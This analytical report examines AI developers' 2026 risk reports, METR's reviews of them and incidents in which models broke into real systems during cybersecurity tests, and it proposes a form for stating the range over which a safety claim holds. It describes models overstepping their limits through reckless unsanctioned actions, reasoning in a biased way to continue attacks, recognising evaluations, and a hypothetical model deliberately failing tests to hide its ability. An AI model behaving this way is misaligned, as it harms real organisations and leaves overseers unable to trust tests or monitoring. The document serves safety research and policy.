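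The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic also chose "low" for automated research, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reached a similar view of METR's own measurements. The commentary also reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened one rating for chemical and biological weapons, although the models had not changed, after finding an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, which detect dangerous requests.

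The misalignment section has no heading like "Scope of Applicability", under which Anthropic had listed the conditions that would cast doubt on its 2025 argument. The closest equivalent is a list of four limitations:

1. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
2. Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
3. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.
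4. Some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

These are the right worries, and the 2025 table had no number for two of them. But the headings list possible errors without specifying what observation would reveal one. For example, they give no equivalent of the fivefold training limit for how large a sudden change would have to be.

The coverage date partly limits where the rating applies, and anyone can check it. Claude Opus 5 came out after 15 July, so Anthropic did not base its rating on that model. But a date doesn't measure how different a later model is. Even for Model 2, which Anthropic did cover and uses only internally, the difference from Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher on a general index of ability, a gap he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well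 models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

### METR's reviews in October and November

METR reviewed the misalignment section first, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

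The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

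The agreement about the rating therefore gives little reassurance about the next model. The argument that models have limited ability weakens with every release, and testers were also finding ability harder to measure. In 2025 Anthropic had hoped to have several independent arguments, but a year later METR still put most weight on what the models could not do.

METR had much more access for the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

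Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is most likely the threshold METR meant. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. First, progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. Second, automated research must be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

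*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

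The disagreement is partly about how to interpret an uncertain estimate. An early warning is more useful if the company acts once it is plausible that the threshold of 2 has been crossed, because waiting until the whole range is above 2 would mean waiting for progress to become considerably faster. The estimate also supports METR's complaint in May. Opus 4.6 had not automated research, but less than a year later AI appeared to be speeding it up substantially.

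People outside the company would have had trouble seeing this. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument, but other researchers could have taken part in it.

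Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of dependence in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can judge the conclusions for themselves.

The reviews also arrived late. METR published its second review 16 weeks after the coverage date. In that time, Anthropic introduced Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks models can handle doubles about every 16 weeks.

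### Tests that a model can recognise

Anthropic's audits are evidence about real use only if models behave similarly in audits and in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. Anthropic left Sonnet 4.5 out of its 2025 report partly for this reason. In August 2026, it still held that evaluation awareness only partly weakened its alignment tests.

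Mowshowitz replies that the effect is largest for dangerous models, the case that matters most, because they have the strongest reason to behave well when they recognise a test. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and safe models always pass the audit. If the audit catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to 0.2%. If dangerous models can often recognise the audit and it catches only 30% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 1.4%, about seven times the remaining risk in the first case.

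OpenAI has faced the same problem. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to Mowshowitz's discussion of the card. OpenAI found this during testing, as Anthropic had with Sonnet 4.5, because signs of awareness often appear in what a model writes. Testers may therefore notice the awareness within weeks, but they need longer to find out how much it changes behaviour, because they have to compare how the model acts in tests with how it acts in situations it believes are real.

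Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tried to recreate one of its cybersecurity incidents in simulation. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was cautious about this result because the models were right about their surroundings. In a real setting, they might have refused, or they might have found a reason to call it simulated too.

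### The test environment was not sealed

The original incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran them without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, to measure the models' full ability. It assumed the environment had no internet connection and told the models so.

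The assumption was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the environments. Neither company knew the connection was open until Anthropic searched its records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems |
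| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its partner and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
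| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

The earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January one for about seven. Another company's accident prompted Anthropic to start looking, and it took a day to find the first three. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The July search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Someone reading 300 randomly chosen transcripts from the search would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the six. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

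Even the large search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

Mowshowitz uses the delay to question Claim 5 of the August report. Anthropic argues there, in part, that a model trying to cause harm inside the company would probably have to try many times, and that staff would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of detection, staff would catch at least one of 20 attempts almost 99% of the time. But repeated attempts don't make detection more likely where nobody is watching. The incidents show that Anthropic had overestimated how well it could see what its models were doing. They don't refute the argument, though, because they took place in an outside company's test environments,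 which it doesn't cover.

The false assumption also made the models' behaviour hard to interpret. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they thought the real systems were part of the exercise. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

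On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. Its researchers had restarted the runs from various points and changed the evidence available to the models. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model, which had seemed to behave best, continued the attack in most of the restarted runs, so its better behavior in the original run may have been luck.

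Anthropic now describes two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a recreated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

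The audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems, but it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain in its testing.

Better containment would have prevented these four incidents, but a separate case shows that poor containment was not the only problem. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of these runs when it published its August rating. It released its own assessment, *An alignment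 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October.

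## How to write a statement of range for a safety claim

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report listed four ways its argument might be wrong, but did not describe what anyone would observe if it were wrong. Chemical regulators have asked for written limits since 2004, and makers of automated vehicles write them too. Their practice and recent rules for AI provide the parts of a short form that a developer could fill in for any safety claim.

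### The domain of a toxicity formula

Testing chemicals on animals is slow and expensive, so regulators sometimes accept a formula that predicts a chemical's toxicity from its structure or physical properties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five things that should accompany such a formula, listed in its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). The third is a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemical for which the formula gives reliable predictions.

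OECD guidance (2007) illustrates this with alcohols, a series in which each molecule has one more carbon atom than the last. Suppose we have measured the narcotic effect of the alcohols with two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms. A line through the results can predict the effect of the one with five. The alcohols with one and eight carbon atoms lie outside the domain, because the first is lighter and the second heavier than any in the data.

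A common way to compute the domain uses a number called leverage, which measures how far a chemical lies from the average of those used to fit the formula. For a formula based on a single property x, it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of chemicals in the fit, x̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all of them. The usual warning value is 3p/n, where p is the number of properties plus one. With one property the warning value is 6/n, and a chemical exceeds it when x is more than √5, or about 2.2, standard deviations from the average.

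The guidance applies this to a formula for the concentration that kills half of a group of fathead minnows, a small fish:

log(LC50) = −0.723 log(K) − 2.159

K measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water. The fit used 86 chemicals, so the warning value is 0.07. Six of the 86 exceed it, and so do two of eight new chemicals. The predictions for those two may be right, but little evidence supports them.

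Leverage covers only the properties in the formula, just as Bernoulli's factor covers only the pendulum's amplitude. For example, adding a halogen atom at one particular position in an ester makes it much more toxic through a different chemical reaction, yet the resulting chemical can have an ordinary value of K and a small leverage. The OECD therefore also describes a stricter check with four stages, which cover physical properties, structural similarity, reactive groups, and changes the chemical undergoes in the body. Predictions for chemicals that pass all four stages are more reliable, but fewer chemicals pass, and the OECD warns that no method gives certainty.

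The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) advises regulators to disregard a prediction for a chemical clearly outside the model's domain, unless they have a good reason to use it, such as when nobody can do the experiment. They should expect more uncertainty for chemicals near the boundary.

### Where an automated vehicle may drive

The equivalent for automated vehicles is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. It can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. One system might be meant only for motorways, in dry weather and below 60 kilometres per hour. When the car is about to leave these conditions, the system has to hand control to a human driver or, if there is none, stop the car safely.

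Regulators use the chemical domain to judge how far to trust a prediction. The vehicle's domain also determines what the system may do from one minute to the next, which is possible because a car can measure its speed and detect rain. Developers have to decide what to measure for a language model before they can limit it in the same way.

### Re-testing rules for AI

Early company policies used computing power and time to set how far a test result applied. OpenAI's 2023 draft policy called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of finetuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of finetuning progress. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a twofold increase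 lowers the reducible loss by about 12% and a sixfold increase by about 27%, so the companies differed considerably in how far they were willing to extend a test result.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that developers typically plan tests during training and before and after deployment. Anthropic's more recent policy also sets a schedule for its overall argument. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says the company commits to a risk report every three to six months. Anyone can check whether a report is late, but neither a fixed period nor a report's coverage date measures how much the models have changed.

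### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a statement of range. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies to the most advanced models. Before putting one on the market, a developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must update it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined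 the justification, for example:

- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's abilities have changed, perhaps through further training, new tools or more computing power per task.
- People use the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings suggest that the original tests were a poor guide to real use.

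If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an update every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The Code makes an exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model, a concept that works like an applicability domain for safety arguments. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been fully assessed or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different route to harm, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from minor increases that do not matter for the risk, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. It can then skip the six-monthly updates and external testing. Because the reference model needs a full assessment, a developer should not be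 able to build a long chain of exempt models, each compared only with the one before.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks the best models can finish triples in that time.

Under the Code, developers choose and justify the trigger points for interim tests, which can depend on time, training compute or user access. They may express a risk estimate as a word such as "moderate", but they must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in ability and for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. When one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer must update its report within a reasonable time, but no permission lapses automatically. The developer must restrict or withdraw the model only if it can no longer conclude that the risks are acceptable.

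### Recording doubts and understanding

A list of conditions is hard to maintain if nobody remembers why each one is there. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, or reason to doubt a safety argument. The card is based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers and has sections for what, why, who, when, where and how. The card includes the event that would trigger the problem, the plan for monitoring it and the risk that remains after any fix.

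One of their example cards concerns a drone that uses radar and cameras to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that the sensors would back each other up. In mixed visibility they sometimes disagreed, and the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed fix keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but according to the card, the fix is not available on every drone, and the drone may still miss some aircraft.

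Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were too vague to use and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." A card makes it harder to write one that vague. They have demonstrated the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how other people use them.

A developer could also produce excellent records that nobody in charge understands, especially if an AI wrote them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want the person who approves a model to support a claim about their own understanding with evidence. That person would have to explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to state what they do not understand and whether that matters.

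The proposal also requires a list of simplifications, with reasons to think each is "true enough" for the decision. The small-angle approximation in the pendulum formula is one such simplification. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them.

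### A form with eight entries

These practices suggest the following entries for a statement of range:

1. The claim
2. The quantity that measures distance from the evidence
3. The interval tested
4. The error expected inside that interval
5. How far beyond the interval the claim extends, and on what grounds
6. Signs that the edge is near
7. Who checks for the signs, and how often
8. What permission lapses when a sign appears

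Anthropic's 2025 table of limits covers the first and sixth items. A physicist could complete the first six for the pendulum formula. The last two matter more for AI because the model and its uses change while people rely on the claim.

### The form filled in for an invented claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot take over a company's computer network without human help. The numbers in this example are invented. Testers build 300 different practice networks and divide the takeover into five steps. The model attempts each step separately on every network, with the earlier steps already done for it. The testers repeat this with three computing budgets.

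| Budget per attempt | Success on each of the five steps | Estimated success on the whole takeover |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 12%, 5% | 0.014% |
| $10 | 50%, 40%, 30%, 15%, 7% | 0.063% |
| $100 | 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 0.24% |

The last column is the product of the five success rates, and it grows about fourfold with each tenfold increase in budget. Extending this trend gives 0.5% at $300, with a 95% range of 0.3% to 0.9% from chance variation in the tests. At $1,000 it gives 1.0%, with a range of 0.5% to 2.2%. The developer can therefore defend a claim of "below 1%" up to $300, but not up to $1,000.

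Multiplying the rates assumes that a network that is easy at one step is no easier than the others at the next. If the same networks were easy at every step, the model could succeed on up to 10% of all the networks with a budget of $100. So the testers also let the model attempt the whole takeover once on each network with that budget. It fails all 300 times, which puts its success rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

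| Entry | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | This version of the model, with its standard tools, takes over a practice network unaided in fewer than 1% of attempts |
| 2. Distance | Computing budget per attempt; any further finetuning or new tool also puts the model outside the range |
| 3. Interval tested | $1 to $100 |
| 4. Expected error | At $100 the estimated rate is 0.24%, with a 95% range of 0.15% to 0.4% |
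| 5. Going further | Up to $300, because the trend was steady over a hundredfold increase in budget; nobody has tested whole takeovers above $100 |
| 6. Signs | Success above 15% on the hardest step at $100; a new prompting method that doubles success on any step; a takeover of a real network |
| 7. Checks | An outside group repeats the hardest step every month and the full test every three months |
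| 8. What lapses | After either of the first two signs, the maximum budget drops to $100 within a day; after a real takeover, or three months without a full test, the model loses internet access |

The 15% threshold gives an early warning. If the true rate on the hardest step stayed at 10%, a check on 300 networks would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If the rate had doubled to 20%, the check would detect the increase about 98% of the time, while the estimated rate for the whole takeover at $100 would still be only about 0.5%.

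Filling in the form also shows that "cannot" was too strong. The claim covers single attempts. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, someone who tried 100 times would have nearly a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer should either limit repeated attempts or make a claim about a series of them.

### False precision

A limit of $300 may be less exact than it looks, because the range of 0.3% to 0.9% accounts only for chance, like the student's confidence interval for g. The range would be wrong if the trend bent above $100.

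But leaving out the number would not make the claim more certain, and it would make mistakes harder to find. Besiroglu and colleagues were able to find the error in Hoffmann's scaling law because Hoffmann's paper had printed an implausibly narrow interval. A reviewer could not check a rating of "low" in the same way. The form also requires the grounds for each extension, so a reader can see whether a limit rests on consistency, on data or only on expectation. The objection is a good reason to record, alongside the error estimate, what the estimate leaves out.

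### Failures nobody thought of

A developer can list only the signs it has thought of that a claim no longer applies. Measuring how far a new case is from the tested ones helps a little, because it can flag an unusual case before anyone knows what is wrong with it. For example, a chemical with high leverage, meaning it is far from the data used to fit the model, deserves suspicion even if nobody can name the reaction that would make it toxic. Regular re-testing also limits how long a forgotten assumption can go unexamined.

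Neither measure works if the change is in something nobody tracks. The OECD gives the example of acrolein, which is considerably more toxic than the well-established formula for its family of chemicals predicts. Similarly, a sign based on the models' scores would not have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The form does not solve this problem. An expiry date limits how long an unlisted failure can do harm, but the failure could still do harm on the first day.

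### Ranges that are too wide

Developers have a commercial reason to claim a wide range, since a wider range permits more uses. In chemistry, a wider range tends to come with worse accuracy figures because, as the OECD notes, a formula generally performs better over a narrower one. The form creates a similar tradeoff by putting the range and the error side by side. In the invented example, a developer that wanted to allow $1,000 per attempt would have to admit that the success rate might be 2.2%.

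This works only if someone else can recalculate the error. A developer could also fill the sixth entry with signs that are unlikely to appear. Gohar and colleagues describe a similar practice, "defeater hacking", in which people select or omit defeaters to make an argument look stronger. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their cards do not prevent it.

How well the form meets this objection therefore depends on the seventh entry. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports without redactions, except those required by national security law, but it needs enough experts to examine them. The people who led the Code's drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff in a statement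 that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

### A model that hides the signs

The error estimate in the example assumes that the model performs as well as it can on the tests. Suppose its true success rates on the two hardest steps at $100 are 40% and 20%, but it recognises the tests and deliberately fails half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The testers will measure 20% and 10%, and will estimate 0.24% for a takeover when the true figure is about 1%. The monthly checks will not reveal this if the model behaves the same way each time, and using outside testers will not help if their tests are equally recognisable.

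Some entries do not depend on the model's cooperation. The developer controls the budget and knows when it has added a tool or finetuned the model. Testers can also try to draw out hidden ability, for example by finetuning a copy of the model to do its best on the task. Samwald and colleagues require developers to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

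These precautions make it harder for a model to hide its abilities, but nobody can yet measure how much hidden ability they miss, so the form does not answer this objection. The developer can add evaluation awareness to the signs in the sixth entry. It should also state in the fourth entry that the expected error holds only if the model performed as well as it could.
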